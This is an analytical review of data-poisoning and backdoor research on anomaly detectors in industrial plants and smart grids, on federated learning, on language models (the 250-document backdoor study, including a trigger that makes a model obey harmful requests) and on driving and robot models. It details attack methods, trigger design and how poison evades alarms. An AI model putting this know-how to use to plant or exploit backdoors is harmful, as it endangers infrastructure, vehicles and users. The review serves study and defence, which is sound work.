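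Poisoning the detector before the attack made the attacker's task harder. Each false reading caused abrupt changes in other signals, and the detector raised an alarm if the attacker had not predicted those changes accurately. Timing also mattered, since the same false readings could shut the plant down at one moment and not at another. After four doses of poison, shutdowns became more common and smaller attacks could cause them, so the poison might stop the plant before the detector had changed enough to miss the attack.

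The researchers therefore built two extra models for each attack. A neural network predicted how the other signals would respond to each dose of poison. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether the plant would shut down. The attacker added poison only when a shutdown looked unlikely, and waited to launch the final attack until a shutdown looked very likely.

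With the detector poisoned, all four attacks succeeded. Without poisoning, it had raised 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. After 4 to 11 poison samples, it raised none in three of the scenarios. In the scenario that had produced 349 alerts, it still raised 71, but these came just before the shutdown, too late to be of use.

The attacks succeeded four times out of four, but only after extensive preparation. The researchers trained the extra models on many trial attacks against the same simulator they later attacked, and the data for one of the shutdown predictors covered 19,537 cases. An attacker could not run so many trials on a working plant without the operators noticing. A real attacker would need an accurate simulation of the target, or much better knowledge of it than most intruders have.

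The researchers also had to abandon back-gradient optimisation in the simulator because the plant's reactions made the method's calculations too noisy. They ran the detector afterwards on recordings of the simulation, so the experiment did not include an operator who might respond to an early alert. However, they suggest that this process's controls may be unusually hard to defeat, so other plants might be easier targets.

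### If the attacker doesn't know the detector

Kravchik and colleagues also used the artificial waves to test an attacker with incomplete knowledge. They computed poison for one detector and then added it to the training data of another.

Some tests changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. The poison still worked in 13 cases with one alternative optimiser and in 9 with another. The paper reports these as success rates of 40 and 28 per cent, based on 32 original successes, but its table lists only 16, which would make the rates 81 and 56 per cent. The researchers may have counted each original success twice, once for each alternative. If so, the poison transferred between optimisers better than they claimed.

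The researchers also tested poison on detectors with a different sequence length from the one it was computed for. Poison computed for a shorter length worked against a detector with a longer one in 18 of 20 combinations, but the reverse worked in only 5 of 20. These tests were easier for the attacker than attacking a real plant would be, because the researchers added all the poison at once, without checking that each sample would get past the alarm.

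Changing the architecture made the biggest difference. Poison computed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a one-dimensional convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters along the signal. The poison lowered the residual by about as much as it had in the autoencoder, but never by enough to hide the attack. This suggests that an attacker needs to know what kind of detector the plant uses. Convolutional networks may still be vulnerable to poison computed specifically for them, which nobody tried.

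### Making the attack harder

The simplest defence is a lower alarm threshold. In the SWaT tests, lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poison, and below a certain point the attack failed. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could reduce the threshold to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, but their main results used a threshold of 0.2, which made the detector less strict than it could have been. When they halved the threshold to 0.1 for three of the attacks, interpolation still hid two of them at every sequence length.

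A low threshold could cause more false alarms in a real plant than it did on SWaT, which contains only a week of normal operation. Over a year, seasons, maintenance and worn equipment would produce more unusual readings. The threshold also determines which readings the detector can learn from. If the process itself shifted by 0.1 between retrainings, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm, and the operator would exclude the readings the detector needed to learn the shift.

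Longer sequences also slow the attacker down. With interpolation, increasing the length from 2 to 30 raised the number of samples needed for one attack from 1 to 15, and for another from 1 to 32. The detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. But the longer sequences stopped interpolation completely in only one of the seven attacks. They mostly delay the attack, which helps only if someone investigates the sensor or replaces the model before the attacker has finished.

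The researchers also tried running two detectors together, one using short sequences and the other long, so that either could raise the alarm. For the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed 8 poison samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone and 62 against both together. This is the most promising result, but the test used artificial waves and the attack still succeeded. Pairing an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work better, because poison transferred poorly between them, although an attacker who knew about both could design poison for the pair.

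The simulated attacker knew about the defences and computed the poison to account for them, which is an advantage of these tests. However, the researchers did not repeat the tests in the chemical plant simulator, where unpredictable reactions might make a low threshold even more effective. Other defences look for poison in the training data itself.

### Evidence since 2022

Other researchers have done little to check these results. In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues wrote in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that corrupted training data had received much less direct study than evasion in industrial detectors. The only studies they cited on poisoning these detectors through online retraining were two of the Kravchik papers.

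Their own experiment is broader but tests a different attack. They contaminated the normal training data in SWaT and trained 11 kinds of detector on it. In some tests they inserted recorded attacks, chosen at random or for their similarity to the average normal reading. In others they added random noise to genuine records. The contamination ranged from 1 to 10 per cent of the original data.

The inserted attacks did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours. Several simpler statistical methods remained fairly stable, and the neural detectors, including two autoencoders, fell in between. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination, so an operator who picks the detector with the best published score may get one that is easy to corrupt.

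Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector offline, with no plant reacting to the false readings, and did not require the contaminated records to pass an existing alarm. Their attacker is more like someone who has altered the historian's archive, or an engineer who has mislabelled it by accident, than someone who has compromised a sensor. These conditions made the attack easier than the one Kravchik and colleagues studied, but it was also weaker because nobody optimised the poison against a particular detector. The results support the general claim that bad training data can make an industrial detector miss attacks. They don't settle whether an attacker could get such data past a working alarm.

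Kim and colleagues mention a backdoor attack on industrial autoencoders by Walita and colleagues, in which the trigger is an unusual combination of actuator states. Such an attacker would only have to change the detector's response to that combination, rather than everything it treats as normal. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues on interpolation and gradient-based poisoning, but report only that such attacks can arise when operators retrain a model to correct for drift.

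*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could gradually poison an autoencoder that monitors an indoor farm. The farm's normal conditions change as the plants grow and the seasons pass, so the operator expects drift and may not notice a little more. After some weeks, the detector would accept a harmful rise in humidity. The paper calls this attack new, but it closely resembles the one that Kravchik and colleagues tested on water tanks. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests poisoning against models that retrain on network traffic from connected devices, and describes the security of such automatically retrained systems as sparsely studied.

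A stronger test would use a physical plant, with a detector that retrains while the process runs and an attacker who has not practised on an exact copy. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai named a real test plant as the natural next step. By 2022 the group had decided against one, because a thorough study would need hundreds or thousands of experiments and some could cause overheating, high pressure or an overflow.

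## Poisoning when many devices supply the training data

An attacker who has taken over one sensor in a plant controls a noticeable part of what the plant's detector learns. Electricity companies and makers of connected devices train models on readings from hundreds to millions of devices, so one false source has much less influence. How many devices attackers need depends on their aim. Making a model generally worse requires a sizeable share of the training data, but a backdoor may require only a fixed number of false examples, regardless of how much genuine data there is.

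### Smart meters that under-report

A smart meter regularly reports a household's electricity use to the utility. Customers have a reason to make it report too little, since that lowers their bill, and utilities can use anomaly detectors to catch those who do. But a utility has to train the detector on readings from its own meters, and some of those readings may already be false, so ordinary theft can poison the detector without anyone planning it.

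Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that monitors 200 homes together. They used three years of hourly readings from the Pecan Street project, with the first two years for training, the next three months for tuning and the last nine months for testing.

The detector tracks the ratio of two averages of the homes' electricity use, dividing the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, by the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. If two homes each use 2 kilowatts, both means are 2 and the ratio is 1. If one meter falsely reports 1 kilowatt, the arithmetic mean is 1.5 and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 1.33, so the ratio drops to 0.89. A cold day that doubled the use of both homes would leave the ratio at 1. The detector keeps a running total of how far the daily ratio strays outside its usual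 range, and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or lower threshold set during training.

The simulated attacker knew nothing about the detector. For three months of the first year, between 20 and 70 per cent of the meters under-reported by an average of 50 to 300 watts. This lowered the lower threshold but also raised the upper one, making the detector more tolerant in both directions. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, explain that the false readings reduced the ratio the detector expected at that time of year, so the genuine readings from the same months of the other year looked too high.

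The defence reduces the influence of extreme values during training. In ordinary least squares, a point's influence on the threshold is proportional to its distance, *s*. The Huber loss caps the influence beyond a chosen distance *β*. With the Cauchy loss, the influence is *β*²*s* / (*β*² + *s*²), which falls once *s* exceeds *β*. If *β* is 1, a point 10 units away has an influence of 10 under least squares, 1 under Huber and about 0.1 under Cauchy.

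The Cauchy loss limited the cost of undetected theft at least as well as the Huber loss, but it caused more false alarms. On unpoisoned training data, the Cauchy detector raised a false alarm every 45.5 days on average. The best Huber version, which weights errors on one side of the threshold more heavily, went about a year between false alarms, as did the detectors without a robust loss. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee recommend that Huber version because they expect poisoning to be rare, while the utility would have to deal with false alarms all the time.

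The utility would lose a modest sum, about $35 a day by the researchers' formula if 120 meters each under-reported by 100 watts. The attacker also needs many meters, since even the lowest setting used 40 of the 200. Widespread theft might involve that many, but a lone intruder would have to break into dozens of household meters or a system they share. The attacker can't add fake meters, because the utility registers each one.

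### Forecasting demand

Utilities forecast electricity demand to decide how many generators to run. A forecast that is too high wastes energy and money, and one that is too low can force the utility to cut customers off. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, describe a 2019 experiment in which Liang, He and Chen altered a forecasting model's training data. They changed the records of past demand, past temperatures or both, and the forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with attack detectors in place.

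Demand records combine readings from many meters, which limits the effect of corrupting some of them. If all homes have the same demand and a fifth of them under-report it by 10 per cent, the total is only 2 per cent too low. Temperatures, however, may come from a single weather service, and an attacker who corrupts that source can alter every training record without tampering with any meters.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) manipulated forecasts in either direction by changing only the temperatures from online weather services. They changed the inputs to a model that was already trained, which is evasion rather than poisoning. But an attacker with the same access could poison the model if the utility stored the false temperatures and later retrained on them.

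Agah and colleagues found far less research on poisoning than on evasion in power grids, and they attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. One poisoning study, *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), applies a two-level calculation, like the one used against plant detectors, to simple regression models that predict total energy use. According to the paper, a national system may collect data from many regions online, where intruders could submit false readings.

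### Federated learning

Many customers do not want to share detailed records of their electricity use. Federated learning lets them help train a model while keeping the records at home. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the model's current parameters.
2. Each device trains the model a little further on its own data.
3. Each device subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the server the difference, called an update.
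4. The server combines the updates, adds the result to the old parameters and starts the next round.

The simplest way to combine *n* updates, Δ₁ to Δₙ, is to average them:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

An attacker can poison a device's local data and let the device train as instructed, or skip the training and make the device send any update the attacker likes. The second attack is more powerful, but the attacker has to control the software on the device. Feeding the device false readings may be enough to poison its local data.

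Suppose ten sites share the tank model *y* = *wx*, and *w* is currently 1.9. Nine honest sites send updates of 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth sends 0.10, the average is 0.10 and *w* becomes 2. If it sends −4.9 instead, the total is −4, the average is −0.4 and *w* falls to 1.5, so one device out of ten is enough to produce the corrupted value from the earlier example.

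The median, which is the middle value or the midpoint of the middle two, is 0.10 whether or not the tenth site is honest. For a single parameter, the median stays within the range of the honest updates as long as fewer than half of the sites are malicious.

A site that poisoned only its data would do less damage. Even if its false records showed that pumping never raised the water, training would not lower *w* below 0, so its update could not go below −1.9. The average update would then be −0.1, and *w* would be 1.8.

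Agah and colleagues mention a study by Qureshi and colleagues that applied the stronger attack to demand forecasting. In that study, compromised participants sent poisoned updates to the server, and Qureshi and colleagues proposed detecting these by grouping similar updates.

### The cost of robust aggregation

Robust aggregation is a rule for combining updates that limits the effect of unusual ones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared many such rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated devices. The third column of the table gives the result of applying each rule to the malicious case above, and the last column gives the accuracy with no attacker present.

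| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result for the ten sites | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds them up and divides by their number | −0.40 | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | Shrinks any update above a size limit (here 0.15), then averages | 0.075 | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest | 0.098 | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages a group of updates that lie close to the others | about 0.10 | 86.2% |
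| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.10 | 84.2% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to the others | 0.10 | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly because honest devices hold different data. Each device trains on only a few photographs, perhaps from only some of the classes, and Krum keeps one device's update in each round and discards the rest.

The milder rules can also exclude honest devices, and an overall accuracy figure may hide this. Suppose seven homes with gas heating send updates of 0.1 to a demand model, and three with electric heating send 0.9. The average is 0.34, but the median is 0.1, the same as if the electrically heated homes had sent nothing. A trimmed mean that dropped the three highest and three lowest values would also give 0.1. The server can't tell from the numbers alone whether those three homes are unusual or malicious. Grouping similar updates, as Qureshi and colleagues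 propose, has the same problem.

Some rules also need a lot of computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 devices. Norm-bounding measures each update only once.

### How many devices an attacker could control

Earlier studies typically assumed that an attacker had compromised 20 to 50 per cent of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is far too many. Google trains its phone keyboard by federated learning. The keyboard has about a billion installations, so compromising 25 per cent would mean compromising 250 million phones.

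They consider 0.1 per cent a realistic upper limit for poisoned data and 0.01 per cent for poisoned updates. For the keyboard, those limits still mean a million phones for poisoned data and 100,000 for poisoned updates. At their price of about $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, and someone who controlled that many could make money more directly through stolen passwords or advertising fraud. This applies the sceptics' argument about easier attacks to federated learning.

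They then tested the strongest attacks they could devise against plain averaging. Their summary of the results gives these accuracies:

| Task | Devices | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shoppers' purchases | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

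Some of these figures are hard to interpret. In their detailed results, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the loss on handwriting at about 5 percentage points for poisoned data and 2 for poisoned updates, which reverses the order in the summary. The figure of 0.01 per cent is also unclear, because that share of 1,000 devices is a tenth of a device.

Their accuracy measure also favours plain averaging, because it is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A model that an attacker ruined in round 400 could still score well for round 399. They say one huge update is enough to ruin a model that uses plain averaging. With 50 devices in each round and 0.01 per cent of all devices compromised, a given round has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including a malicious one, but over 500 rounds the chance rises to about 92 per cent. An operator who had saved earlier versions could go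 back to a good one, but would first have to notice the damage.

The results for robust aggregation are more convincing. With norm-bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, realistic numbers of compromised devices reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Even after 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of devices sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also stopped most data poisoning. Simple defences therefore seem to work well against attacks on overall accuracy in very large networks.

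Many physical systems have far fewer devices. In a group of 200 meters, one compromised meter is 0.5 per cent of the total, five times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. In their separate analysis of groups of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. They dismiss poisoned updates in these groups as impractical because the attacker would have to remain inside a professionally run company for a long time. That argument is weaker for infrastructure, which state-sponsored groups commonly attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues also concede that an insider at the company that makes an app could plausibly reach a double-digit percentage of devices, though such a person could probably take over the server too.

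Their experiments covered only attacks that make a model worse in general. They acknowledge that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even though such labels fail to cause general damage on an unprotected system. Later research on backdoors includes *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), which is about attackers who plant better backdoors by anticipating the updates that other users will send.

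### The 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest models had more than 20 times as much genuine text as the smallest models given the standard amount for their size.

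The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on their share of the training text.

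Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained an existing model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of genuine examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

These backdoors were simple, and the researchers did not test whether those planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. In another experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

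### Share or number

The tank model can show why the share matters for one attack and the number for another. In the earlier example, one false record hardly changed *w* once a thousand genuine records contradicted it.

Adding a second parameter, *v*, changes the model to *y* = *wx* + *vz*, where *z* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The genuine records all have *z* = 0, so they fix *w* at 2 but contain no information about *v*. The attacker adds one record with the trigger, in which two minutes of pumping raise the water by 1.75. Training then gives *v* = 1.75 − 4 = −2.25, regardless of the number of genuine records, and the model fits every record perfectly.

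Language models are far more complicated, but an arbitrary trigger phrase has a similar advantage because it rarely appears in genuine text. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, which would also explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

Many compromised devices could easily produce 250 false examples. A meter that reports hourly would produce that many in less than eleven days. But the finding about language models does not apply directly to sensor data.

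Sensor readings usually vary within a narrow range, so a pattern the attacker picks as a trigger may also occur naturally. If the tank's records included 500 genuine cases with *z* = 1 and a normal rise of 4, *v* would be only −2.25 / 501 ≈ −0.004. The genuine data would again dilute the poison, so the attacker would need to supply a larger share of the data. The trigger also has to be consistent with the physical process and get past any alarm that screens the training data, whereas an attacker can put almost any text on a web page.

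The models also differ in size. The smallest language model in the study had 600 million parameters, while the smart-meter detector learns only two thresholds. That leaves no room for a separate response to a trigger, so an attacker can only widen the thresholds for everyone, which takes many meters. A detector that retrains regularly on new readings might also gradually lose a backdoor, as the language model did when it trained on clean text.

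A backdoor in sensor data would be most likely to work in a large model with a trigger that never occurs in normal operation, such as the combination of actuator states that Walita and colleagues used against industrial autoencoders. Cameras give an attacker many more options, because an image can include a sticker or object that appears in none of the genuine training images.

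## Backdoors in driving and robot models

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that find lanes, steer cars, predict traffic and control robot arms. Most tests used stored images or simulators, and a few used real objects or machines. None of the studies described here attacked a car or robot in commercial use.

### How a model learns a backdoor

The best-known early example is BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017. Their model recognised US road signs but read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

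Suppose an attacker adds 50 photographs of stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed-limit signs, to 950 ordinary photographs of stop signs. Apart from the stickers, the two groups look the same. A model that ignores the sticker has to get one group wrong, but a model that uses it can get both right. Training reduces the average error over all the examples:

*L* = (1 − *p*) × *L*(clean) + *p* × *L*(poisoned)

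Here *p* is the poisoned share, 5 per cent. The easiest way for the model to make both errors small is to learn which output goes with the sticker, so training adjusts the parameters to encode that link.

Engineers usually test a finished model on ordinary examples, so the test measures only *L*(clean). If five of 10,000 test photographs happen to include the sticker, the backdoor can lower the model's measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

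The attacker needs the model to recognise the trigger in different light and from different angles without reacting to everything that looks similar. If the backdoor activates by accident, it may cause errors in ordinary tests that reveal it.

### Mud and cones on the road

A lane-detection model turns a camera image into a series of points along each lane line. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a patch of mud or a traffic cone as the trigger, because a person checking the training images would be less likely to notice these than a plain square or sticker.

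They used an image generator to add the mud or cone to training photographs, and changed the lane labels to suit one of three attacks, which made the lanes disappear, shifted them sideways or rotated them. To choose where to put the trigger, they used gradients from a similar model to find the part of the road that affected its output most.

Liao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the training data and knew which model the victim would use. Knowing the model mattered much less than having the data. In the sideways attack on one model, the success rate was 77 per cent when the mud was placed using that model's own gradients, 71 per cent using a different model's gradients and 69 per cent with random placement. An attacker who can edit the images and labels could therefore succeed without knowing much about the model.

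The main tests poisoned 10 per cent of the training images. On CULane, a set of images mostly from city streets, the mud trigger's average success rate ranged from 66.5 to 76.4 per cent across four models. A white square in the corner of the image, in the style of BadNets, succeeded 47 to 67 per cent of the time. On TuSimple, a set of motorway images, the mud trigger succeeded 81 to 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean city images fell by between 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points.

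These success rates are percentages of lanes and lane points, so they do not measure the share of journeys on which a car would go wrong. In the sideways attack, a point counts as a success if it lands within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted it. Before poisoning, one of the models placed only 75 per cent of its points within 20 pixels of the true lanes on ordinary images, so the attack's 74 per cent success rate on that model was close to the highest it could reach.

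The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned images. Poisoning 1 per cent of the images (177 photographs) gave a 64 per cent success rate on that model, and increasing the share from 3 to 15 per cent made almost no difference. This fits the finding from language models that a small number of poisoned examples may be enough. However, Liao and colleagues did not vary the amount of genuine data, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share.

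The researchers then photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and ran 100 of the photographs through a poisoned model. The attack's success rate was 57 per cent, and 62 per cent on another 50 photographs with mud. Digitally adding rain, blur or obstructions to the cone photographs lowered the rate to between 45 and 49 per cent.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the attack is a real threat to lane detection on the road. The photographs show that a model trained on artificial cones can react to a real one. But no car steered by the false lane lines, so the test doesn't show whether a car would have left its lane.

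Cones are also common on real roads, so ordinary ones could set off the backdoor and expose it. To keep their triggers distinct from ordinary objects, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity, and they report that its false-positive rate was as low as 8.2 per cent on TuSimple. If ordinary cones set off the backdoor at close to that rate, it would be discovered after a vehicle passed a few roadworks.

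### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors triggered by the movements of other cars rather than by an object. In one attack, the victim's car suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same moment, one on each side.

The attack targets a driving policy that outputs steering and throttle commands directly. The policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, using recorded drives and their rewards without trying actions of its own. The attacker can add drives to the records and change the actions and rewards in them, but does not know the training algorithm.

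Chen and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might work for an outside company that labels driving data. Developers use these companies, and the makers of two well-known driving datasets credit one with labelling theirs. But someone who labels the vehicles in a recording does not necessarily have permission to change the records of how the car steered or what reward it received, so the example accounts for only part of the access the attack requires.

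To create the triggers, the researchers described each manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this car enters that area between the third and fifth seconds". A program simulated the attacking cars, scored how well their movements matched the description, and changed the cars' starting positions and speeds until the movements matched.

At first, a policy trained on data that was 10 per cent poisoned swerved even when only one car passed. In tests on situations like this, which only resembled the trigger, it failed to complete 78 to 100 per cent of its trips. Failures fell to between 0 and 13 per cent when the training data also included examples of these situations with normal driving, equal in number to the poisoned examples. The attacker therefore has to supply about twice as much data as the 10 per cent figure suggests.

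In the main tests, the poisoned policies failed 56 to 100 per cent of their trips when the trigger appeared, depending on the manoeuvre and the difficulty of the map. Some also drove worse even without the trigger. On the hardest map, one failed 33 per cent of its ordinary trips, compared with 18 per cent for a clean policy. A developer might well notice that difference.

The training method also mattered. The trigger made a policy that only imitated the recorded drives stray further from its normal route, but did not make it fail more often. On the hardest map, the policy failed 31 per cent of its trips with the trigger and 35 per cent without it.

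Chen and colleagues wanted to use manoeuvres that rarely happen by chance as triggers. In a sample of recorded US traffic, they found that 0.13 per cent of passes involved two cars passing together. If other vehicles pass a car 100 times a day, it will encounter this trigger about once every eight days, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars will encounter it about 1,300 times a day, so the cars would start swerving long before the attacker had chosen a target.

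All the tests ran in the MetaDrive simulator, which gave the policy ready-made measurements of its surroundings instead of raw camera or lidar data. A real car has to estimate where other vehicles are from such data, and its errors could hide the trigger or make an ordinary pass look like the trigger.

### A rider who disappears

Some experimental driving systems include a world model, which predicts the next few video frames from the last few. A separate action module plans the car's path from the world model's internal representation of what is about to happen. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a world model so that it would predict an empty road when a cyclist or motorcyclist was approaching.

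The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. The attacker edits the rider into four consecutive frames of a recorded drive and leaves the next four unchanged, so the model learns to predict a clear road when it sees the rider. The frames it learns to predict are genuine, and the attacker doesn't change the steering data, so an inspector who checked only those frames and the steering data would find nothing wrong.

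The attacker in this study can add video to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the world model, but can't alter the action module or its training data. The table gives the results with 5 per cent of the video clips poisoned. An action counts as unsafe if the car should slow down or stop but the planned path carries on.

| Model | Road user | Missing from the predicted scene | Unsafe action | Both |
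|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Poisoned | Yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Poisoned | Blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The clean model also lost the yellow rider in almost a fifth of the tests, so the backdoor does not account for every failure. Poisoning raised the joint rate by about 74 percentage points.

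Shuai and colleagues present the lower rates for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle as evidence that the backdoor responds to a specific trigger. Those rates are still high enough that an engineer who tested how often the model lost track of ordinary riders might discover a problem without knowing the trigger. The comparison omits how often the clean model lost the same two road users, which would be useful to know.

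On ordinary scenes, the poisoned model scored better than the clean one on both the quality of its predicted images and the accuracy of its planned path, so general test scores would not have revealed the poisoning.

The size of the test set is uncertain. Shuai and colleagues list 28 validation clips for the 5 per cent setting, but 92.5 per cent of 28 is not a whole number, so the main results must come from a different set. If that set was also small, a few clips could noticeably change the percentages.

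The researchers used recorded drives, so the planned path had no effect on the frames that followed. On a real street, the rider would keep coming closer while the system made new predictions. The backdoor might erase the rider every time or fail once, early enough for the car to brake. The joint success rate fell to 64.8 per cent in a looser test that included clips where the rider appeared in only some of the four frames. Shuai and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to cars with several kinds of sensor or to systems whose actions affect what they observe next.

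### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. For an arm, each output is typically a small change in position and rotation, plus a command to open or close the gripper.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It lists 15 backdoor attacks on models that control robots and just one defence. Only two of the attack entries mention a physical arm.

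TrojanRobot, one of the two attacks on a physical arm, adds a corrupted vision-language model to the robot's software to interpret the camera input. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the other attack, BackdoorVLA, in simulation and on a Franka arm. Several of these researchers later worked on the survey.

BackdoorVLA's trigger has two parts, an object in view and the word "magic" in the instruction. The researchers poisoned 4 per cent of the model's training demonstrations. In each one, they included both parts of the trigger and replaced the recorded movements with those for a different task. In the physical test, the normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. The researchers trained one poisoned model to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin instead when the trigger appeared, and another to put the chicken on the plate.

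The physical arm carried out the attacker's task in 50 per cent of trials. In simulation, the averages for three models were 75, 52 and 48 per cent, and results for individual task groups ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. The study's abstract gives an average of 58.4 per cent for "both simulated benchmarks and real-world robotic settings", but this is exactly the average of the three simulation results.

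The physical arm used the model that had averaged 48 per cent in simulation, so moving to a real machine did not obviously weaken the attack. However, the tasks differed, and the researchers collected the physical demonstrations themselves. A model trained on more varied data, in less controlled surroundings, might behave differently.

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a task of the attacker's choice. Li and colleagues also re-ran BadVLA, an earlier attack that disrupts whatever the robot is doing when the trigger appears. Its average success rate in simulation was 98 to 100 per cent for all three models. But this measure counts every failed task as a success for the attacker, including any that the robot would have failed without the attack.

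BadVLA may also require more access. *AttackVLA* classes it as data poisoning, while the later survey classes it as manipulation of the training process. An attacker who controls the training program can do much more than one who can only add some false demonstrations. If BadVLA needs that control, its high success rate is weaker evidence of what outside data contributors could achieve.

The sceptics' question about easier attacks applies to BackdoorVLA because its trigger includes a word. Someone who can add a word to a robot's instructions could perhaps just tell it to throw the chicken away. The backdoor would be more useful if the robot refused harmful instructions, or if the attacker could persuade an innocent user to include the word. For simpler effects, an object may be enough to trigger the backdoor. In TabVLA, another attack that Li and colleagues re-ran, an object alone made the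 simulated robot release its grip in 74 to 97 per cent of tests, depending on the model.

### How close the tests come to a product

The studies use different measures of success, so the percentages in this table do not rank the attacks by strength.

| Test | Study | Success with the trigger | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored road images | Liao and colleagues | 66.5–95.4% | Real triggers and a moving car |
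| Photographs of real cones and mud | Liao and colleagues | 57% and 62% | A moving car |
| Recorded drives with a rider edited in | Shuai and colleagues | 86.2% | A real rider, and any effect of the car's actions |
| Driving simulator | Chen and colleagues | 56–100% | Real sensors and their errors |
| Robot simulator | Li and colleagues | 48–75% | A physical robot |
| Robot arm in a laboratory | Li and colleagues | 50% | Commercial equipment and working conditions |

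The arm test was the only one in which a backdoor changed the movements of a real machine. It is good evidence that someone who controls a small part of a robot's training data can make the robot carry out the wrong task. The driving studies are evidence only about individual models, which a commercial car would normally combine with other sensors and software.

Other sensors could defeat some of these attacks. If a backdoor made the camera model miss an approaching rider, a radar would still receive an echo, and a separate program that brakes for any close echo would still work. But if one model learns from the camera and radar together, an attacker who can edit its training data might be able to poison both. The survey of embodied AI lists the fragility of systems that combine several sensors among the field's overlooked problems. Extra sensors would also do little against the attack by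 Chen and colleagues, because the passing cars are real and better sensing would only make the trigger easier for the model to recognise.

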